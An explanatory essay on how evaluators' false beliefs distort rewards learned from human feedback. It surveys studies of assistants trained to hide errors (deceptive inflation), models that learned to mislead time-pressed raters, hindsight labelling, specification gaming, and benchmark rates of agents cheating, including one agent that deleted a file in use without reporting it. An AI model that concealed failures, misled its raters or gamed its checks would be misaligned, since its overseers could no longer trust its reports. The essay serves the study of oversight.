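A person can answer a robot's questions or judge its work only if they know what it has done. In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray of OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

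The labeller who thought the grid wrapped around was wrong about the dynamics. These evaluators could have understood the dynamics perfectly and still been wrong about what had already happened, because the video didn't show the gap between hand and ball. Users of AI assistants can make the same mistake when the assistant runs programs or reads web pages in the background and they see only a short report.

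### What standard training learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a labeller of this kind. The agent passes through a sequence of states s with a total true reward G(s). The labeller sees only observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind them. The labeller's score for the observations is the expected reward under that belief:

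score(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The probability of preferring one set of observations to another is the usual logistic function of the difference between their scores.

The labeller compares complete runs, so the partial-return formula would be correct if the labeller could see everything. But the standard learner credits each score to what the agent really did, not to what the labeller thinks it did. If each state always produces the same observation, unlimited labels lead the learner to the return function

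G_obs(s) = score(O(s))

plus a constant, where O(s) is what the labeller sees when s happens. Training then favours the policy whose runs look best on average. In the robot-hand case, a run in which the hand stops in front of the ball earns nearly as much as a real grasp, or exactly as much if the labeller can't tell the two apart.

### How to read a silent log

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software. It first installs a driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, try to install a second package openly, or try to install it with error messages switched off. Installing the second package adds 10 points, and failing to install it subtracts 5. The labeller also dislikes hidden failures, so these subtract 1 more point.

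The labeller reads only the log, which records every success. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the labeller can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Suppose they consider both equally likely. Stopping gives a total of 1 and a hidden failure a total of −5, so a log with no mention of the second package scores −2, while an openly reported failure scores −4. If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are as follows.

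| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average | Average by the labeller's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on these labels produces an assistant that hides its errors. To prevent this, the labeller would have to be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a silent log hides a failure. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the trained agent's behaviour changed exactly where this calculation predicts.

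The labeller's belief may be correct when they give the labels. If an early version of the assistant stops early as often as it hides a failure, 50% is the right probability. After training, the assistant never stops early, so every silent log now means a hidden failure and the same belief is badly wrong. Lang and colleagues show that a labeller who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would score it correctly on average. A real labeller would have to keep revising their belief as training changed the agent, and the developer would have to keep collecting new labels.

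### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the labeller's score for a run is too high or too low:

overestimate(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimate(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They average each over the runs a policy produces, then compare the trained policy with one that is truly optimal.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the trained policy has a larger average overestimate than the optimal policy and a higher average score from the labeller.
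- *Overjustification*: the trained policy has a smaller average underestimate than the optimal policy but a lower true return.

The assistant that hides errors shows deceptive inflation. It fails half the time, and the labeller scores each failure at −2 instead of −5, so the average overestimate is 1.5, compared with 0 for open attempts.

Overjustification means sacrificing too much to give the labeller accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their software example, the default log shows only failures, so a successful installation produces no output. The assistant can switch on a detailed log that also shows successes, but the labeller finds it tedious. Suppose success adds 5 points, or 4 with the detailed log, and failure subtracts 1. Half of all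 attempts succeed, and the driver is again worth 1 point.

| After the first installation, the assistant | True average | Labeller who thinks 10% of silent logs mean success | Labeller who thinks 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Tries with the default log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Tries with the detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The sceptical labeller trains the assistant to use the detailed log, so the assistant loses half a point on average just to prove that it did the work. The trusting labeller trains it to stop without trying, because that labeller already gives silence most of the credit for success. Stopping this way is deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, since the labeller slightly underestimates a real silent success and never underestimates stopping. That definition is broader than the name suggests, because an assistant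 that stops early isn't justifying anything.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever partial observation leads training astray. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is best by the labeller's scores but not truly best with one that is truly best but not best by the labeller's scores. It follows from a simple identity:

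average labeller's score = true average + average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher labeller's score than the optimal policy but a lower average true return. The identity then implies that it has a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. A larger overestimate with a higher score is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate with a lower true return is called overjustification.

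Neither definition mentions intention. Lang and colleagues call behaviour "deceptive" if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and a robot hand could do that without representing anyone's beliefs. An overestimate alone doesn't show that training has gone wrong, since the labeller may also overestimate a truly optimal policy.

### When the learner knows what the labeller believes

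A learner that knew B could credit each score to the sequences the labeller had in mind. Lang and colleagues ask what the labels would then reveal, given unlimited data. They prove that the labels determine the return function up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, which consists of every change G′ that some reward function could produce and that satisfies

Σ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every possible o

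Such a change cancels out in the labeller's expectations, so it has no effect on any label. It can still change the best policy, unlike the changes to the reward that potential-based shaping allows.

In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the labeller considers the two cases equally likely, the labels determine only their average value. Both successes are worth 10 points, but rewards of 12 for a success with error messages off and 8 for one with them on would produce identical labels. Under those rewards, attempting the installation averages 4 points with error messages off and 2.5 with them on. A learner could therefore know exactly what the labeller believes and still train the assistant to hide errors.

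The example with the detailed log has no ambiguity. Because a run's total reward is a sum over its states, the learner can work out from the fully visible runs that stopping has a total of 1. The sceptical labeller scores a silent log at 1.5. If x is the total for a silent success, then 1.5 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x, which gives x = 6, the correct value.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on four versions of these tasks, with an artificial labeller.

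| Task and labeller | Standard learner | Learner that knows the beliefs | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden; 50% of attempts succeed; labeller thinks 50% of silent logs hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Tries openly |
| Errors can be hidden; 10% succeed; labeller thinks 90% hide a failure | Tries openly | Stops | Stops |
| Success is silent; 50% succeed; labeller thinks 90% of silent logs mean success | Stops | Uses the default log | Uses the default log |
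| Success is silent; 50% succeed; labeller thinks 10% mean success | Uses the detailed log | Uses the default log | Uses the default log |

Modelling the labeller's beliefs gave the optimal policy in three of the four cases, while standard training gave it in none. Ambiguity caused the failure in the top row. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. So only the successes in the two tasks without ambiguity are dependable.

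The learner in this test also received the labeller's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. If there is ambiguity, the outcome can be worse than if the learner had ignored the beliefs. They construct a case in which a return function fits every label but leads to a worse policy than standard training does.

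### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

It is hard to imagine anyone assigning probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré suggest that people think about a few features instead, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. Each run has a true strength for every feature, and the labeller has a believed strength after seeing the observations. With w for how much the labeller values each feature,

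true return = Σ w × true strength

labeller's score = Σ w × believed strength

Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand near ball", each either 0 or 1. In one clip the hand stops in front of the ball but appears to grasp it, so the labeller believes the features are (1, 1) and gives the clip a score of 10. In another clip the hand is clearly beside the ball, so the labeller believes (0, 1) and gives it 0. A learner that is given these beliefs can infer that grasping is worth 10 and being near the ball is worth 0. It then assigns no reward to the first clip, because the hand never grasped the ball, even though the labeller scored that clip at 10.

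But if the labeller thinks the hand has grasped the ball whenever it is near, their only beliefs are (1, 1) and (0, 0). We can then infer from the labels that the two features are worth 10 together, but not how those 10 points are divided between them. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity of this kind remains. For example, a model is complete if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the labeller believes in at some point.

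Features can also describe a labeller who sees everything but can't judge it. Someone may see every line of a long mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it has the feature "correct".

The main practical obstacle is that developers don't have a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré therefore define when a substitute model *covers* the true one: roughly, when it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback compatible with the true model. If the substitute is also complete, the learner can use it instead. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, since interpretability researchers can already map some of these onto concepts people understand. They offer this as a research direction and report no experiments. The learner would also need to know which features each run really has, so something other than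 the labeller would have to detect a real grasp.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

A rater can see all of a chat assistant's answer but may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after preference training. They used small models of the time, with about 7 billion parameters, so their figures are not estimates for current assistants.

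In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

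The researchers trained one reading model on a reward fitted to people's judgements of answers in this task, and another on a general reward fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, to imitate the simple checks evaluators had made in a pilot study.

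| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training made readers more likely to approve the answers but barely changed how often the answers were correct. With the task-specific reward, readers judged the answers less accurately than chance.

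Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the change wasn't due to a gullible few. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wrong outputs from models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

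The cause of the flaw is less clear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received only about the first tenth of a typical passage, which was too little to determine the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. It could therefore learn to argue persuasively but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

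Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Some of the original effect therefore came from the older model or the way the researchers had prompted it.

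Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published within *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They point out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and say they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. Many raters do lack that time, but the people in their own study had the passage and three minutes to consult it, while the reward model had none of it. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and Chandna and colleagues note that these labellers also had several sources of information that the reward model lacked. Many of their labels may have been right, in which case the problem was that the reward model saw less than its labellers did.

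Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the programming task or the task-specific training. The original results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular trained models, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training has this effect, or about whether raters' false beliefs cause it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems, though through feedback from users rather than hired annotators.

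### Ratings given after the outcome

Users can also be wrong about consequences that have not yet appeared. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice and discover a week later that the television lacks a feature they needed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared training on ratings given right after a conversation with training on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

They built chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer chose among three products and had one essential requirement. The chatbot could see a table of product features that was hidden from the customer. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two televisions met the requirement at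 $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one had a utility of 0.77.

A large language model played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, made its decisions and said which service it preferred. For the hindsight labels, it found out whether the product it had bought met the requirement before giving its preference. The table shows the results for one model trained by reinforcement learning, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

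| Training labels | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning about the purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The immediate labels accurately reflected what the simulated customer preferred, given its beliefs. But the chatbot's answers had shaped those beliefs, so training could raise the rating by making the customer too optimistic. Lang and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on what the agent says.

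Liang and colleagues' solution is to generate the outcome with a world model that doesn't see the conversation. The world model may be wrong, but what the chatbot tells the customer can't influence its errors, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. In one test, they simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own small model. This was less accurate, but the trained chatbot still reached a utility of 0.12.

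They also calculate how much of the future a labeller needs to see. If the labeller sees N steps of correct consequences, the difference between two scores is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points if the labeller sees no later steps and about 0.05 if they see 50.

Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on 200 participants in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

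| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, though one chatbot left them worse off on average than buying nothing. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is the clearest evidence here from human raters that ratings based on false expectations can hide a bad policy.

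A language model supplied the training labels, however, so the study does not test training on human labels. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and they agreed every time. The significance tests may also overstate the certainty, because they count each participant separately even though the chatbots' replies were written in advance and people in the same scenario saw much the same material. But Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the ten scenarios.

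Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem, in which labellers mispredict the future, from that of Lang and colleagues, in which labellers can't see part of the present. The two problems overlap in the shopping task, because the television's features are fixed before the customer gives any rating and the outcome only reveals them. Hindsight is also easy to simulate in this task, since a table of features is enough to determine whether a purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

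Labellers can also lack relevant information in hindsight. In one failure from the paper, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and could learn from the outcome only that it had the right racks. The purchase had a utility of 0.81 instead of 1, but the customer would have had no reason to lower the rating. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with full information about every product, which would expose an omission like this, but real customers rarely learn about the products they didn't buy.

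## What the cases share, and how they differ from specification gaming

The shopper who never hears about the cheaper dishwasher and the supervisor who confuses two switches make different mistakes, but their answers both depend on a goal and a belief. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, a helpful assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. If she is also wrong about which food is healthier, an assistant that keeps serving vegetables gives her neither the taste nor the health she wants.

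The seven cases compare as follows.

| Case | What the person gets wrong | How the belief enters the answer | What the surrogate reward absorbs | Remedies tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game | Little, after screening | Through the van's prospects after each clip | The advantage of each step | Regret formula, training, rewording |
| Wrap-around grid | Where a step off the left edge leads | Through the value of the last state | A reward at the left edge | Separate value function, clips with the same end state |
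| Arcade ladder and held parcel | Nothing | Through correct forecasts (in the parcel example) | A reward for getting close to the goal | New labels during training |
| Car near a cliff | How often the trained car will slip | Through the expected result of each action | Too much boldness or caution | Videos of the car driving |
| Misjudged robots and controls | What the actions do | Through the behaviour the person expects or chooses | A taste for the mistaken action, or for caution | Inferring beliefs from ratings or practice tasks |
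| Two switches | Which switch is safe | The supervisor writes it into the reward | A reward for the unsafe switch | Inferring expectations, then asking |
| Partly visible assistant | What the assistant did | Through the histories the labeller imagines | Credit for hidden failures | Modelling beliefs, rating after the outcome |

### Four points of entry

For tasks without chance, one expression covers most of the preference models in these cases:

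score = average of [G + V(last state) − k V(first state)]

The average is over everything the labeller thinks may have happened, G is the partial return, and V is what the labeller believes the value to be. The number k measures how far the labeller allows for the starting position. It is 0 for the bootstrapped return, 1 for the negative of regret, and about a half for the people in the delivery game. A false belief can enter at four points.

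A labeller's belief about what follows the segment affects their preference through V(last state). This belief was wrong for the labellers who thought the robot could climb stairs or leave the grid on one side and return on the other.

A labeller can be wrong about what the agent could have done instead. This belief sets V(first state), the best total reward that the labeller thinks was available at the start. Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 per step, is ten steps from its destination, and drives two steps along the shortest road. Its true regret is 0. A labeller who imagines a six-step short cut from the starting point calculates a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, the same as for a van that really drove two steps the wrong way. V(first state) cancels when two clips start in the same state, so an error in it matters most for ratings of single clips and for pairs that start in different states.

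The cliff-road illustration in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* shows two ways the car can fall. It may slip while trying to copy the drive in the clip, or it may copy the drive correctly and fall later. V(last state) covers only the later fall. A labeller who expects the car to slip while copying the drive is judging how well the agent will carry out the behaviour, which neither the clip nor V(last state) includes.

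**The labeller's belief about what happened out of view** determines which histories go into the average and how much each one counts. The evaluators who thought the robot hand had grasped the ball gave too much weight to histories in which it had.

The labeller's beliefs about the environment cannot affect the labels if the labeller sees everything that matters, both clips start in the same state, both finish the task or end in the same state, and the labeller judges only what happened. The labeller must also be able to answer the question without a forecast. If both drives are complete, this is possible for "Which drive went better?" but not for "Which drive should the car learn from?"

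Keeping beliefs out of the labels causes a problem when outcomes depend on luck. A labeller who judges only what happened will prefer a lucky drive along the cliff to a safe drive inland. If the clips include few falls, the learner will underestimate the danger, even though every label is accurate for the clips it compares.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

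Two well-known examples involve rewards for progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances. If the agent gains a point for moving a metre closer and loses none for moving away, it gains another point on every loop that takes it a metre in and back out. A potential-based bonus would subtract that point when the agent moved away. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described a boat race in which the agent earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. The designers wanted it to finish laps quickly, but it drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

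Like the switch supervisor, these designers rewarded a means to an end, but they needed a different kind of correction. The supervisor only needs to learn that the left switch is the safe one. The boat's designers could have known every rule of the game and still not worked out that circling would earn more than racing. By Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition, a supervisor who understood the game and could work through every policy would reject the boat's reward. A supervisor who confuses the switches would accept the bad reward however carefully they reasoned.

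The boundary is not sharp, because a designer who doesn't foresee the circling is also wrong about what the agent will do. But that error comes from not thinking through the reward's consequences, rather than from misunderstanding how the environment works.

Specification gaming is still common in some agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more figures from the same test.

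| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates also depend on how the testers define and detect cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Its automated monitor may miss some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Efroni's benchmark contains coding tasks with loopholes planted so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

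In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. If the user had wrongly believed that nobody needed the file and had told the agent to delete it, the team would still have lost the file. But the agent would have been following instructions, so a test for cheating would probably have found nothing wrong. A low cheating rate is therefore little evidence that an agent's reward is unaffected by people's false beliefs.

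An agent can also learn to cheat because its labellers have false beliefs. If the labellers see only a message that the space is free, they will reward the deletion, and training on their labels will encourage similar deletions.

### Other errors in surrogate rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts surrogate rewards, or proxies, by how they differ from the true reward. Its examples come from a traffic system that should keep journeys short and avoid needless acceleration.

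- *Misweighting*: the surrogate has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- *Ontological error*: it uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- *Wrong scope*: it covers only part of the problem, such as speeds on highways but not on local streets.

These categories describe the error in the reward, not its cause, and a false belief can lead to any of them. A labeller who overestimates the chance of a fall gives too much weight to avoiding the cliff. The switch supervisor rewards a button press instead of the safe state, and the labeller who reads only a log rewards what the log covers.

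Pan and colleagues wrote nine surrogate rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. On five of the nine, agents with more capacity scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the surrogate reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars, and merging slows them all from 30 to 25 metres per second. If one car stops and the other 19 keep going at 30, the average is 28.5, so stopping scores better even though one car never arrives.

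### Correct labels and a misleading feature

A learned reward can also fail when the labels are correct in every sense. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues used a script to compare examples of simulated robot behaviour by their true reward. For each of three tasks, they trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons, then used the model to train a robot.

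| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the data did little to distinguish "the spoon is near the mouth" from "the spoon is not far in front of the mouth". The learned reward used the signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, and increased as that distance fell. The trained robot therefore got extra reward by moving the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the person's head.

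The robot had learned successfully from a bad reward. Its behaviour scored an average of 277 under the feeding reward model, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues contrast this with goal misgeneralisation, where the training reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something that only correlates with it.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. But across the experiments, a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons poorly predicted how well a robot trained on it would perform.

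The feeding error involves behaviour that the labels hardly covered. A labeller who saw the spoon behind someone's head would mark it down. But on the wrap-around grid, the labeller has seen clips that end at the left edge and likes them, so a reward model that fits those labels is wrong about behaviour they do cover.

### Who has the wrong model?

So far it has mostly been the labeller who is wrong about the environment, but the learner or the simulator can be wrong instead.

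**The learner may be wrong about the person's options.** The shopper in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* took the flashy package of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one. Suppose a robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer flashy packaging or more peanuts for the money, and that the shopper values the preferred package 1 point more than the other. If the robot thinks the shopper compared both packages, it raises the probability that the shopper prefers flashy packaging from 50% to 73%. After ten such purchases, it is more than 99.99% sure. If it knew that the shopper had noticed only one package, it would stay at 50%, because a choice from a single option gives no evidence of what the shopper prefers.

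The shopper lacks information, but the harm comes from the robot's assumption that they had it. The paper finds that this kind of error can do the most harm when the person and the robot's model of the person each have options the other lacks, and the best option is one that only the robot considers. In one simulation, a person demonstrating routes assumes that every route has to end at the goal, and crosses lava to get there. The robot thinks the person could also have chosen a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, so it treats the lava crossing as a deliberate choice and infers the wrong rewards.

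Errors about options are not always harmful. In the paper's randomised tests, the median loss was zero for every type of error. The paper also proves that losses and gains cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles reversed.

**The learner may have an inexact model of the dynamics.** In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that must infer the state from observations. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. One shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, one depends on how accurate the learner's model is, and one comes from a correction that keeps the estimate stable. Therefore, more comparisons alone can't guarantee an accurate reward.

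Errors in the inferred state can build up, since each estimate starts from the last. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action. It is 0 if some pair of states never leads to the same next state, and 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one. κ_Φ measures the overlap between observations in the same way. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6, so the next state can depend only weakly on the current one. On a grid where every move succeeds, κ_P is 0 and the condition can't hold. The error might still stay small, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

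**The simulator may be wrong.** Many agents train in a world model. In the maze example from *RENEW*, the impossible route through a wall takes 3 steps and the realistic one takes 7. If each step deducts 1 point, a labeller who judges by partial return will choose the shorter route about 98% of the time. Even if the labeller knows that walls are solid and the learned reward is exactly right, an agent trained in this simulator will try to walk through the wall.

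*RENEW* proposes asking about realism instead. The paper argues that people easily spot gross violations of physics, which is plausible, but its experiments don't test this because the labels came from a script with access to the true dynamics. Learning a simulator from scratch took about a million labels to match the accuracy gained from 1,000 recorded transitions, but repairing an existing simulator took far fewer. With 1,600 labels focused on transitions where the simulator's predictions were least certain, its accuracy on 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. It rose only to 93.2% when the simulated clips started from evenly chosen states.

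A simulator error and specification gaming can look the same. In an aeroplane game that Pan and colleagues used, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting. The bug is a loophole in the rules if the game is the whole task, but a simulator error if the game stands in for real flying.

### Tests that tell the failures apart

A developer usually can't tell what caused a robot's bad behaviour from the behaviour alone. Five tests can narrow down the cause. The table shows what each test should find if the system has only one fault. These predictions are based on how the faults work, not on experiments.

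| Fault | Correct the belief and ask again | Compare clips with the same end state | Add more labels of the same kind | Train harder | Show the full final behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about what follows | Labels change | Error goes away | Error stays | Error appears early | Labeller objects |
| Correct forecast treated as reward | Nothing to correct | Error goes away | Error stays | Harm may grow | Labeller objects |
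| False belief about hidden events | Labels change | Error stays | Error stays | Harm may grow | Labeller objects if it includes the hidden part |
| Misleading feature | Labels don't change | Error may stay | Error mostly stays | Harm may grow | Labeller objects |
| Loophole in a written reward | Reward doesn't change | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Harm grows, perhaps suddenly | Designer objects |

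To test whether a false belief is responsible for the wrong reward, the developer can give a random half of the labellers accurate information about the environment, then ask everyone to compare the same clips again. The other half serves as a control, because people may change their answers just from being asked twice. The driving videos and the study of the elf on slippery ground suggest that such information can change answers. The information may also change how much people care about risk, so the developer should ask for forecasts as well as preferences. If the informed labellers' answers barely change, the belief is probably not the cause of the wrong reward, unless they didn't take in the correction.

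**Another test compares clips with the same end state.** The developer fits one reward to all the pairs and another only to pairs whose clips end in the same state. If the reward for standing at the foot of the stairs appears only in the first fit, it came from what labellers expected to happen next. This test can't show whether their expectation was true, so it works best together with the first test. It also doesn't remove the effect of false beliefs about something hidden during the clip.

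Adding more labels on similar clips doesn't correct a shared false belief, and it does little about a misleading feature if every clip shows the spoon in front of the mouth. Clips of the trained robot are more informative because labellers will mark down the ones where the spoon is behind the head, and retraining on those labels should correct the reward. New clips won't help with the arcade ladder if the labellers overvalue progress.

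A developer can **vary the optimisation pressure**, as Pan and colleagues did by changing the size of the network, the length of training and the precision of the agent's actions. A simpler version is to use the learned reward to pick the best of two clips, then the best of a thousand. The staircase reward favours the wrong clip even when there are only two, while a loophole may not appear until the search is wide enough to find it. The developer also needs an independent measure of the true reward, such as a careful check of a few results. Good results at low pressure are only weak reassurance, because performance fell abruptly in some of Pan and colleagues' tasks as the pressure increased.

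It makes sense to start by showing the labeller the final behaviour, including the outcome and anything that was out of view, because this test shows whether the system has a fault at all. A labeller who expected the robot to climb the stairs will see it turn round and make the detour. But if the log still hides errors, the labeller will approve another hidden failure. If labellers still approve after seeing everything, the learned reward may match what they want, and the developer may want something else.

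### Several faults at once

One system can have several of these faults. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments apparently produced rewards for both progress and near misses. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the readers were short of time and the reward model did not have the passage.

One fault can also mask another. Suppose labellers' belief that the parcel robot can climb gives the stairs 3 extra points. The reward model also gives the ramp 4 extra points for daylight, because the ramp is beside a window and most successful clips happen to be bright. The robot therefore goes to the ramp, which is correct. If the developer fixes the daylight error, the stairs lead by 3 points and the robot starts making its detour. The developer might then wrongly conclude that daylight mattered after all.

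An error in the simulator can also spread to the labellers. If the simulator wrongly lets the robot climb stairs, labellers who watch the simulated clips will believe that it can. They will prefer routes that use the stairs, the reward model will fit their choices, and the trained robot will do well in the simulator. Showing labellers the final behaviour would reveal the problem only if the clips came from the real robot.
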